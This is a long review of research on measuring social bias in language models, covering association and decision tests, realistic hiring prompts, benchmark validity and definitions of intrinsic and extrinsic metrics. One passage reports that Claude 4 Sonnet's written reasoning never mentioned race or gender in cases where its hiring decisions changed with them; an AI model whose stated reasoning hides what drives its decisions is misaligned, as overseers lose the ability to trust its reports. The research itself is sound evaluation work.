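In psychology, explicit bias means attitudes towards a group that people consciously hold and can report. Implicit bias means automatic associations, which psychologists measure indirectly, for example with the reaction times of the Implicit Association Test. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) notes that the two correlate only weakly in people. Psychologists disagree about whether the indirect tests reveal personal prejudice or associations that anyone would absorb from their surroundings.

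For language models, "explicit" and "implicit" describe how researchers test for bias. To test for explicit bias, they ask the model openly about a group, for example whether women are bad at managing people. Tests for implicit bias use a task that never states the stereotype, such as matching words with names. Bai and colleagues stress that measuring a bias indirectly doesn't show whether a model, or a person, is conscious of it.

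*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) explains that "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe where a bias resides, while "implicit" and "explicit" describe how openly it is expressed. A recruitment classifier that misses female surgeons has an extrinsic bias even though it never expresses an opinion about women.

Researchers label the same tests differently. Abramski and colleagues classify prompted word association as intrinsic, though it is measured from a model's output, because it stands in for the model's internal associations. Bai and colleagues reserve "intrinsic" for scores computed from vectors and call their decision test extrinsic. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) treats word associations, generated text and decisions as three forms of implicit bias.

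The human distinction between implicit and explicit attitudes may not carry over to language models. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) found that implicit and explicit measures agreed more closely in models than in people. A model uses the same weights to respond to both kinds of prompt, so the prompts may bring out the same associations in different ways.

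### Matching words with names

The word-association test of Bai and colleagues gives a model a shuffled list of words and asks it to write one of two names or group labels after each. If the labels are "girl" and "boy" and the words are school subjects, the score is:

score = share of the words given to "girl" that are humanities + share of the words given to "boy" that are sciences − 1

The score is 1 if every choice fits the stereotype, 0 if there is no pattern, and −1 if every choice contradicts the stereotype. In one run, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five of the seven humanities and two of the seven sciences, and "boy" after the rest. Its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

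The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models, three Llama 2 chat models and Alpaca. They covered 21 stereotypes: nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health, a category that includes age and disability. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21. In one large round of tests, the models' average scores ranged from 0.03 for the smallest Llama 2 model to 0.41 for Claude 3 Opus.

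The scores for race depended heavily on the labels. In the same round, the average was 0.71 when models matched pleasant and unpleasant words with "white" and "black", but −0.03 when they matched them with typical white and African American surnames. Surnames such as Miller and Johnson reveal little about race, which may explain the low figure. The high figure may partly reflect negative associations of the colour black that have nothing to do with people.

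*Aligned but Blind* (2025) supports this explanation. It compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the training that steers a model towards its developer's values. Alignment lowered explicit racial bias from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised implicit bias when the labels were "black" and "white". The aligned model seemed to treat these ambiguous words as colours, so its safeguards about race had no effect. When the prompts included racial names, it gave stereotyped answers only 38.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from random answers. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found that further alignment training of two small Llama 3.2 models reduced explicit bias but left implicit bias roughly unchanged.

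Association scores also depend on whether a model reasons before it answers. Apsel and Jones repeated the test on newer models, using the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. Switching on reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18 but made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. For OpenAI, they compared two different models: GPT-4.1 scored 0.41 and the reasoning model o3 scored 0.13. A prompted score therefore applies to a model under the settings tested, and an auditor who tests the model without reasoning may get a misleading result for a product that uses reasoning.

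### Predicting GPT-4's decisions

For their decision test, Bai and colleagues had each model write short profiles of two people and then assign each person one of two options. In one prompt, a Black and a White preschooler enter a drawing competition, and the model decides which child should draw "painful" and which "joyful". The score is the share of decisions that disadvantaged the marginalised group, so 0.5 means no bias. The models were also biased on 19 of the 21 stereotypes in this test, though less strongly than in the association test.

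To find out whether associations predict decisions, the researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt. They fitted a logistic regression to 617 responses:

log-odds of a discriminatory decision = 0.457 + 0.986 × association score

Each one-point increase in the association score multiplies the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. By this formula, the probability of such a decision is about 61% when the score is 0 and about 81% when it is 1. GPT-4 would therefore make discriminatory decisions more often than chance even with no measured association.

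Bai and colleagues also calculated WEAT scores from embeddings. The table, from their supporting information, gives each measure's correlation with the decisions.

| Measure | Across single prompts | Across stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted associations | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Embeddings | 0.19 | 0.47 |

The prompted associations predicted GPT-4's decisions better than the embeddings did, but the researchers used embeddings from a separate OpenAI model because GPT-4's own vectors are private. The lower correlations are therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4's vectors would predict its decisions. The difference between 0.65 and 0.47 could also be due to chance, since there were only 21 stereotypes.

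A smaller experiment used Llama 3 8B, whose vectors are publicly available. Prompted associations again predicted decisions, while WEAT scores from the model's last layer did not. The last layer may have been a poor choice, since across stereotypes its scores correlated with the prompted associations at 0.30, compared with 0.73 for the thirteenth of the model's 32 layers. The researchers did not report whether scores from the middle layers predicted decisions.

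The design of the GPT-4 experiment also made agreement between the association and decision tasks more likely. The two tasks used the same names and words, much as Sivakumar and colleagues used the same WinoBias sentences before and after prompting. GPT-4's associations were still in the prompt when it made its decision, so a model that had just written "Ben" after "management" may have continued the pattern. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity of the tasks may make the decision test less realistic.

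The bias was smaller when GPT-4 considered one person at a time and answered yes or no. It agreed to favourable assignments about equally often for marginalised and other groups (0.97 and 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1), but it agreed to unfavourable assignments more often for marginalised groups (0.85) than for others (0.59).

### Chilean surnames

Abdullah X tested the link between associations and decisions with 30 Chilean surnames, of which ten are typical of the elite, ten are common and ten are rare. The rare names helped check whether models were responding to status and not just to unfamiliar names.

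To measure association, the study asked each model to divide 100 probability points among possible universities or types of school for a person with a given surname. The association score is the average number of points given to high-status outcomes for elite surnames, minus the average for common surnames. To measure decisions, the study had models rate 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and only the name changed between versions. The last column gives the elite surnames' advantage in standard deviations.

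| Model | Association, in points | Advantage in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 |

The results ruled out an effect larger than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction for five models, but were too imprecise to do so for the two GPT models. Llama 4 Maverick was the only model with a statistically detectable preference for elite surnames, and it had one of the weakest associations.

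These figures are more informative than the weak correlations reported earlier. If surnames hardly affect any model's decisions, an association score has almost nothing to predict, and the correlation will be weak however well the score measures associations. The main finding is that Gemini and Claude link elite surnames strongly with high status and still rate the applicants almost identically.

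Whether a model readily stated the association also made no obvious difference. When the prompt allowed models to answer that a surname was insufficient evidence, four always did so, while Gemini still inferred the status of every elite surname. Abdullah X had planned to repeat some tests and run others in English, but cancelled them when spending passed a preset limit of $6.75. Without the repeats, it is unclear how much the scores would vary between runs.

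### Why the results differ

In the Chilean study, a model had relevant evidence about each applicant and could rate two applicants equally. In the other study, GPT-4 had only profiles it had written itself and had to give one person the better option, which left more room for stereotypes, as BBQ's ambiguous questions do. Abdullah X still found no reliable advantage for elite surnames after removing the explicit weights for the four kinds of evidence, so a strict scoring formula is probably not what suppressed the effect.

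The studies also differed in how closely the association matched the decision. Bai and colleagues measured an association between Ben and management, then asked whether Ben should lead a workshop on management. Abdullah X measured an association between surnames and schools, then asked for a rating of someone's merit. A model can accurately guess an applicant's school from their surname without treating the school as a reason to hire them.

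The studies also used different units of comparison, so both results can be true. The GPT-4 result comes from comparing prompts and stereotypes within one model, so it suggests that an auditor could use associations to find the topics on which GPT-4 is likely to discriminate. The Chilean result comes from comparing models, as well as pairs of surnames within them, and does not support choosing a model by its association score. Bai and colleagues did not report a correlation across their eight models, but they found that larger models had stronger associations, while decision bias was unrelated to size.

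### Removing the association before the decision

Neither study changed an association to see whether the decisions changed too, whereas Arzaghi and colleagues did this by training models to unlearn gender stereotypes before fine-tuning them.

The standard unlearning method, which makes a stereotyped answer less likely and its opposite more likely, could overshoot. It lowered the probability of Gemma's stereotyped answers from 0.81 to 0, so the model always gave the opposite answer and was completely biased in the other direction. To avoid this, a modified version also penalises the squared difference between the two probabilities. With this version, the probability of Gemma's stereotyped answers was 0.45.

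The gains in fairness did not correspond to the size of the intrinsic change. Phi had the smallest reduction in the gap between stereotyped and opposite answers, yet after fine-tuning it was fairer in all nine comparisons. Gemma was fairer in eight and Llama in six. Arzaghi and colleagues say they did not establish a "direct or monotonic relationship" between intrinsic scores and fairness on the tasks. They suggest that Llama's stereotypes may be more entangled with other things it has learned.

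They also tried self-debiasing, which uses extra prompts to make a model revise its answers. It reduced Llama's intrinsic gap by only about a quarter, far less than unlearning did. But on the employment data, self-debiasing cut the difference between the shares of women and men predicted to have jobs from 0.051 to 0.021, while unlearning cut it only to 0.045. The method with the better intrinsic score can therefore have the smaller effect on decisions. This doesn't show that unlearning is useless, since self-debiasing has the advantage of acting on the task itself.

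The experiment compared each model only before and after unlearning. To find out whether more unlearning brings more fairness, researchers would need to apply it at several strengths and measure the decisions each time.

### Taking only the top answer

The size of a bias can also change at the last step, when software turns a model's probabilities into a single choice. Suppose a model gives every woman a 52% probability of deserving a loan and every otherwise identical man 48%. If a bank approves everyone above 50%, it will lend to all the women and none of the men. If the probabilities are 92% and 88%, the difference is still four percentage points, but the bank will lend to everyone.

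In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) studied this effect in six decision models. These models return a probability for each possible answer, and the software that uses them normally acts on the most probable one. One task was to guess whether a girl, a boy or a non-binary child had written a phrase that gave no clue to gender. Leaving non-binary answers aside, Cloudflare's clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59, but "girl" made up 89% of its top answers. This result comes from only eight phrases.

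A similar increase appeared on BBQ's ambiguous gender questions. Perplexity's model gave the stereotyped person an average probability of 0.65 relative to the other person, but when its answer was a person, it was the stereotyped one 81% of the time. Some of this increase may come from selection, because the model answered "unknown" to all but 43 of the 570 questions.

In more realistic decisions, counting only each model's most probable answer removed most of the differences. Havinga gave the models 70 yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans, visas and transplants, varying the person's age, race and gender. Five of the six models gave women a significantly higher probability of a favourable answer than men, by at most 1.5 percentage points on average. Changing a man to a woman changed the most probable answer in only 1% to 3.5% of 3,150 pairs, mostly in the woman's favour. For Jev,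 a commercial model, some of these changes were noise, since 1.4% of its answers changed when Havinga sent the same requests again.

This may help to explain the GPT-4 results. Bai and colleagues ran their main experiment at a temperature of 1, so GPT-4 sometimes gave less probable answers. At a temperature of 0, where it nearly always gives the most probable answer, the regression coefficient rose from 0.99 to 2.21, and they suggest that the lower temperature strengthened the link between associations and decisions. The Chilean study used numerical ratings, which do not turn a slight preference into an all-or-nothing choice. But an employer who set a cut-off for those ratings could still reject applicants near it because of a small difference.

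Some makers of decision models advise customers to act only on confident answers. Havinga found that this removed many stereotyped answers on BBQ but often made the remaining answers more one-sided. IBM's model named a person in 347 of the ambiguous gender questions, and 76% of those answers (about 264) fitted the stereotype. Of the 212 answers that passed the confidence threshold, 85% (about 180) did. Havinga recommends testing a model at the threshold its application will use.

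## Whether benchmark scores predict bias in realistic use

Havinga's advice to test a model at the threshold its application will use raises the broader question of how closely any test resembles real use. BBQ is an extrinsic metric, but as Lum and colleagues point out, few people would ask a chat assistant to guess whether an unnamed girl or boy is better at maths. They call evaluations like this "trick tests", which are contrived, context-free scenarios used to look for a simple link between a model's output and a trait such as gender. They consider the gap between trick tests and real use more important than the one between intrinsic and extrinsic metrics.

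They propose RUTEd evaluations (pronounced "rooted" and short for Realistic Use and Tangible Effects), which give the model a task that people really use it for and look for biases that could affect someone. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* similarly criticizes bias audits for putting experimental control ahead of ecological validity, which is how closely a test resembles ordinary use.

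### Bedtime stories, personas and English exercises

Lum and colleagues compared a trick test with three realistic tasks, all about gender and occupation. They adapted the trick test from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The researchers give the model an unfinished sentence such as "accountant is" and add up the probabilities the model assigns to 11 male words, such as "he" and "boy", and to 11 female words. They scale the two totals to sum to 1 and repeat this for the 40 occupations in WinoBias.

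The realistic tasks use the same occupations. The models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, short paragraphs for people learning English, and user personas, sketches of imaginary customers that designers use to plan a product. Lum and colleagues suggest that stories could influence which jobs children think are open to them, and that personas could influence whose needs a product meets. They generated 30 or 64 texts for each occupation and task, depending on the model, and counted a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male.

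They calculated three scores, each an average over the 40 occupations. In the formulas, p is a probability in the trick test and a share of the texts in the realistic tasks:

neutrality = mean of |p(male) − p(female)|

skew = mean of (p(male) − p(female))

stereotype = mean of (p(gender that holds most of these jobs) − p(other gender))

A perfectly balanced model scores 0 on all three, so a high neutrality score means the model is far from neutral. An invented example with two occupations shows how the scores differ.

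| Model's texts | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of carpenters male, 90% of nurses female | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 90% of carpenters male, 90% of nurses male | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Lum and colleagues then ranked the models by each score and calculated the rank correlation between the trick test and each realistic task.

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
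| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The nine correlations average 0.12. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the trick test correctly identified the least biased model in three of nine comparisons, as often as a random choice would. Among all the models it could rank, it never identified the least biased one.

### How much seven models can show

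The study covered nine models: three sizes of Llama 2, four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral. The researchers could not get next-word probabilities for GPT-4 or Mixtral, so the correlations in the table are based on the other seven. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would detect it about one time in five. The 0.57 for skew in bedtime stories is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.9. The seven models also come from only two families, so they are not independent evidence.

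The failure to pick the least biased model is also weak evidence. There is about a one in four chance that nine random choices among seven models would all be wrong. For skew and stereotype, Lum and colleagues also counted the lowest score as the least biased, even if it was negative, so a model that made every character female would have the best possible skew.

Their baseline also limits the conclusion. They write that even extrinsic metrics fail to predict bias in realistic tasks, but their trick test scores next-word probabilities, and most language model researchers call such metrics intrinsic. They did not test BBQ because turning its multiple-choice questions into long texts would have required too many arbitrary changes. The experiment therefore provides little direct evidence about whether BBQ predicts bias in stories or personas.

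The better evidence about extrinsic metrics comes from comparing the realistic tasks with one another, which Lum and colleagues could do for all nine models. Averaged over the three scores, the rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and English exercises, and 0.18 between personas and English exercises. A single correlation across nine models must reach 0.70 to be significant, so these figures do not rule out a moderate link. The researchers conclude only that there is too little evidence that one task reliably predicts another.

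If the tasks are unrelated, no general benchmark could predict bias well in all of them. When three sets of scores are uncorrelated, no fourth set can have a correlation above 0.58 (1/√3) with all three. The low correlations in the table would then reflect the variety of ways people use language models as much as any fault in the trick test.

Lum and colleagues have not validated their own tasks either. They based the tasks on media reports of how people use chatbots, not on records of real conversations, and did not check whether the generated texts affected anyone. They warn that an English teacher should not choose a model from these results alone, and should instead test models for the intended use.

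### The same results by occupation

The trick test did better at showing which occupations a model treats as male or female. Lum and colleagues tested the three Llama 2 models with ten wordings of the trick test and ten of each of three realistic tasks. They averaged over the wordings and ranked 40 occupations by gender skew. In every model, the rank correlation between the trick test and each realistic task was between 0.33 and 0.66, above the threshold of about 0.31 for significance with 40 occupations. Housekeepers and receptionists were among the most female jobs in both kinds of test, and construction workers and carpenters were among the most male. The most female jobs looked more female in the trick test than in the realistic texts, while jobs in the middle, such as lawyer and baker, looked more male.

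The stereotype score gave more extreme results. Its correlations were between 0.67 and 0.89 for personas and English exercises, but between −0.65 and −0.20 for bedtime stories. A negative correlation could arise if the trick test leans towards men overall and the stories lean towards women, because male jobs would then look most stereotyped in the trick test and female jobs in the stories. A shared lean would similarly inflate a positive correlation.

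Lum and colleagues nevertheless describe the correlations across occupations as mostly close to zero. Many of the low figures come from comparing a single wording of one test with the average over ten wordings of the other. Those correlations are usually much weaker than when both tests use the same number of wordings, and they don't explain why. The averaged results suggest that a short test can help find the occupations a model is likely to stereotype, at least for some tasks, even if it can't rank models. Sivakumar and colleagues found a similar contrast when they compared bias before and after prompting.

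Wording affected scores more in the trick test than in the realistic tasks. That makes the trick test noisier, which alone would weaken its correlation with any other measure.

### Whether bias benchmarks agree with one another

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures what people say it measures. Without a perfect measure to compare against, social scientists can check for convergent validity, meaning that a test's results correlate strongly with those of other tests of the same concept, and discriminant validity, meaning that they correlate less strongly with those of tests of different concepts. For example, a new bathroom scale's readings should correlate strongly with those of other scales and less strongly with those of a tape measure.

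In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas to language models. They ran 53 instruction-tuned models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model was hardly better than the median one, and four whose results depended too much on the format of the answer. They then calculated the rank correlation between every pair of the remaining 48.

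Reasoning benchmarks mostly ranked the models in similar orders, but many of the correlations between bias benchmarks were close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore make a model look better or worse than its competitors by choosing a different bias benchmark.

Desai and colleagues found that models' bias scores depended more on the benchmark's design than on whether it tested for race or gender bias. On average, the correlation between race and gender scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same trait from different benchmarks. This is evidence against treating "gender bias" as a single trait. If it were one, a model's rank on BBQ's gender questions should match its rank on another benchmark's gender questions better than its rank on BBQ's race questions.

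They then found that BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

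Accuracy therefore partly measures general ability. Manduru and Domeniconi found that the bias score can be near zero because a model guesses, so a report should give both accuracy and the bias score.

The accuracy result is only weak evidence against BBQ, because general ability improves performance on many benchmarks at once and Desai and colleagues did not control for it. BBQ's low correlation with other bias benchmarks is also weak evidence, because those benchmarks hardly agree among themselves. Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement does not prove the tests are badly made, since bias may consist of several separate things. For example, a model can stereotype nurses and still give women and men the same credit decisions.

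Their study compares benchmarks with one another, not with real use. They also left out the word-association and decision tests of Bai and colleagues because the tests had no licence, and stopped collecting data on BOLD because the scores were too close to tell the models apart.

### What AI companies report

Weaknesses in BBQ matter because companies use it to describe their models. Lum and colleagues note that Google and Anthropic had both presented a lower BBQ bias score as an improvement on earlier models. Desai and colleagues checked which of their benchmarks appeared in 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026, and found BBQ accuracy in three of the releases.

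| Release | BBQ's role |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Only bias benchmark |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | One of two bias benchmarks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | Only bias benchmark |

They list no bias benchmark for the other eight models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies may have tested those models for bias in other ways, but customers had no shared benchmark for comparing them.

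Anthropic was still using BBQ in June 2026. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's safety tests, lists three "bias and integrity" evaluations: BBQ, political even-handedness and election integrity. BBQ is the only one of the three aimed at stereotypes about social groups. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of even-handedness, which checks whether a model treats opposing political views with equal depth and engagement. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on its bias and integrity evaluations.

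Even if every company published BBQ results, a difference between two bias scores could come from the scoring formula rather than the models, as *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* warns.

### Hiring prompts with realistic details

Lum and colleagues' experiment left open whether an extrinsic test can miss bias that appears in more realistic use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, provide evidence that it can. They had models decide whether to interview job applicants, and changed the names on real CVs to suggest that the applicant was Black or White, male or female. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between otherwise identical applicants.

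Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate nearly eliminated such differences. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this with short prompts. The racial gap, averaged over four anti-discrimination instructions, was below 2 percentage points in all four open models they tested. They then kept the instructions and added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

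With these details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had also shown almost no bias with the short prompts, but had gaps of 6 to 9 points when the employer was Meta. All the gaps favoured Black applicants over White ones, and the gender gaps, which were generally smaller, favoured women. A benchmark that counts stereotyped answers would not have predicted a bias in this direction. Meta's description mentions people from all backgrounds, but removing such phrases made little difference.

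The effects of different details were hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to reason before answering, the gap in the Meta condition disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone. An auditor who tested only one of these prompts could have judged the models fair or unfair depending on which prompt it was.

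The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. Its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that their prompts were not fully realistic. Most lacked the detailed job description that a real employer would normally provide, which might give a model more relevant grounds for a decision. They cite a large 2025 study by Jiafu An and three co-authors that did include job descriptions and found gaps of only 1 to 2%. Karvonen and Marks's highest figures also come from the most biased combinations of model and prompt, so they don't represent the usual gap.

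### Changing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias by editing the models' activations, the internal vectors a model computes as it processes a text. They gave each model simple artificial texts about people of different races and genders. For each layer, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gave one direction associated with race and another associated with gender.

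They then made every activation neutral along these directions:

new activation = old activation − (component along the direction − midpoint) × direction

The midpoint is halfway between the two groups' averages. If the average component is 3 for texts about White people and 1 for texts about Black people, the midpoint is 2, so components of 2.8 and 0.9 both become 2. Bolukbasi and colleagues set the component to zero in their word vectors, but doing so in Gemma 3's activations left the model unable to give valid answers.

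The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in the alumni network of a college such as Morehouse, which has mostly Black students. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than half a point for two models, by 1.1 points for Gemma 3 27B and by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B.

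Gonen and Goldberg showed that removing a direction from word vectors can lower a bias score while leaving much of the bias in place. Karvonen and Marks measured hiring decisions, so their result does not depend on an intrinsic score. They found that the models' internal representations of race and gender influenced the decisions. But measuring those representations might not have predicted the bias, since the same models made nearly unbiased decisions when the prompt was short.

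### Searching for bias in conversations

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a program that writes questions resembling those people ask chatbots, has another model judge the answers, and then varies the questions that produced the most bias. The judge gives a high score only if the user did not ask for the bias and the bias is irrelevant to the question. Some questions suggest a person's group only through a first name or other stereotypical details. The program can find problems that a fixed benchmark misses, but because it searches for the worst cases, its results do not show how often ordinary users encounter them.

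*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that most of the variation in fairness scores comes from how researchers construct prompts, and that this choice can reverse a conclusion about bias. It proposes replacing question-and-answer tests with observations of how models behave in conversations with one another.

Even a realistic conversation shows only what a model writes, so measuring tangible effects requires following what happens to people. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases in which AI systems did well on standard measures but served people badly. In one, a healthcare system used patients' expected cost to insurers as a stand-in for medical need, so too few Black patients were enrolled. Checking how accurately it predicted costs would not have exposed the problem, because the harm came from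 using cost to decide who needed care.

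## Where the line between intrinsic and extrinsic can be drawn

An evaluator of that healthcare system could check how accurately it predicts costs, or who gets care because of it. In older work on evaluation, the first check would be called intrinsic and the second extrinsic. Under Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' definition, neither is intrinsic, because neither involves examining embeddings. Researchers now use the two words in at least three ways, so those who agree on what a test measures may still label it differently.

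### Three definitions

Under the definition by location, a metric is intrinsic if researchers compute it from a model's internals and extrinsic if they compute it from the model's outputs. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues count only embeddings as internals, while Cao and colleagues, like most later authors, also count word probabilities.

Under the definition by stage, a metric is intrinsic if researchers apply it before the model is adapted to a task and extrinsic if they apply it afterwards, as in the work of Ladhak and colleagues on summaries. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) also calls intrinsic bias "upstream bias", and applies the term only to medium-sized models that are pre-trained and then fine-tuned.

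The definition by purpose is closest to the original meaning. A metric is extrinsic if it comes from a task that someone needs done. Some evaluation guides are stricter. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that people work with, uses a writing assistant as an example. Measuring its grammatical accuracy or asking users to rate its features is intrinsic. An extrinsic evaluation would recruit people to write with it and see how it affects their style, productivity and satisfaction. By that standard, nearly every bias metric that researchers call extrinsic is intrinsic. WinoBias and BBQ, for example, measure a system's answers, not their effect on anyone. Whether a metric is extrinsic also depends on what the evaluator treats as the system, as with the translation program and its human editors.

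Bias evaluations can be classed as intrinsic or extrinsic by whether they measure vectors or outputs, whether they take place before or after adaptation, or whether they involve a task. With static embeddings, these three definitions usually agreed. Researchers computed WEAT from vectors, before adaptation and without a task, whereas they evaluated a finished classifier by its outputs on a task, after adaptation. Fine-tuning and prompting made other combinations common.

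### The same tests under each definition

The table applies the definitions to seven tests. "Purpose" has the weaker meaning here, a task that someone needs done.

| Test | By location | By stage | By purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT on word2vec | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| StereoSet on GPT-2 | Intrinsic if word probabilities count as internal | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| BBQ on a base model | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Unclear |
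| BBQ on a chat model with a system prompt | Extrinsic | Extrinsic if instruction tuning or a prompt counts as adaptation | Unclear |
| Few-shot WinoBias | Extrinsic | Extrinsic if a prompt counts as adaptation | Unclear |
| Probe inside a fine-tuned classifier | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
| Word-association prompt on a chat model | Extrinsic | Extrinsic if instruction tuning counts as adaptation | Intrinsic |

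Only WEAT is classified the same way under all three criteria without qualification. BBQ and WinoBias are unclear by purpose because people need questions answered and pronouns resolved, but nobody needs the answers to these particular test items.

Researchers disagree about whether BBQ is intrinsic or extrinsic. Lum and colleagues call it extrinsic because it tests how a model behaves, while Arzaghi and colleagues call it intrinsic, presumably because it isn't tied to a particular application.

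The stage definition works badly when developers adapt a model only with a few solved examples or a system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation). *Bias after Prompting* draws the line at the task prompt. It measures accuracy on the bare continuation from word probabilities and accuracy after prompting from generated text, so a difference between the two could come from the prompt or from the change in measurement method.

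The choice of definition affects what a reader would conclude when the metric is a probe. Orgad and colleagues used a probe to find gender information that a classifier's final layer concealed. A survey that defined intrinsic metrics by stage would omit this result, even though the result concerns the inside of a model.

### An intrinsic test that uses only outputs

Abramski and colleagues define intrinsic bias by location, but call their word-association method an "output-level approach" to it.

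Abramski and colleagues start from free associations. Three models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku) and a large group of people had been asked for the first words that came to mind in response to about 12,000 cue words, with up to three responses on each of 100 rounds. They turn each set of responses into a network of words. The more often "dog" prompts "cat", the stronger the link between them.

One way to measure an association is to place "activation" on one word, such as "woman", let it spread through a network of linked words, and then repeat the process from another word, such as "man". At each step, a word keeps half of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours, with more going along the stronger links. In a simplified example, "doctor" ends with an activation of 0.2 when the process starts from "woman" and 0.3 when it starts from "man", so it has a male association.

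Tests with 25 stereotypically female and 25 stereotypically male adjectives found gender stereotypes in all three models and in people, whose stereotypes were the strongest overall. On religion, people were less biased than the models. Mistral and Llama 3 gave more positive results for "muslim" than for "christian", while people did the opposite.

Abramski and colleagues built the networks themselves and did not compare them with the models' vectors. They cite evidence that activation in such networks tracks how quickly people recognise a word after seeing a related one. That supports the method as a model of human memory, but it doesn't show that a language model's internals have the same structure. The results can also depend on how the researchers scale the activations. For feelings about American political parties, one standard scaling made people appear to feel every emotion more strongly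 towards Republicans, including both joy and sadness. The researchers chose a different scaling because its results agreed better with a theory of emotions.

They suggest that earlier studies found weak links between intrinsic and extrinsic bias because those studies computed intrinsic scores directly from the models' internals. Their study measures no decisions, so it does not test this explanation. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how well the networks predict behaviour in areas such as recruitment.

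The label "intrinsic" makes sense here if it describes what the researchers want to study rather than the source of their data. But then almost any test could be called intrinsic, because a researcher can treat any answer as evidence of an internal association.

### Counting completions instead of reading probabilities

In the 2024 version of their paper, Lum and colleagues argue that even the definition by location fails for word probabilities. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

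1. A language model can write by drawing each word at random according to the probabilities it has computed. If it completes "The surgeon said that" many times, the share of completions that continue with "he" approaches the probability of "he".
2. Researchers call a score intrinsic if they read the probability directly, but extrinsic if they count words in generated text.
3. The same quantity can therefore be intrinsic or extrinsic, depending on how they compute it.
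4. So the line depends on "details of implementation" and not on the content of the test.

Conversely, if an extrinsic test depends on a single word, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer, a researcher can read the probability the model assigns to that word instead of having the model generate it. A longer text is a sequence of such words, each with a probability that depends on the words before it.

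Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.70 and "she" 0.30, so the gap is 0.40. A researcher who cannot see the probabilities generates n completions and finds that a share p of them contain "he". The estimated gap is 2p − 1, and its standard error is:

standard error = 2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 30 completions and p at 0.70, the standard error is 2 × √(0.21 ÷ 30), or about 0.17, so an estimate between about 0.07 and 0.73 would be unsurprising. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 8,400 completions.

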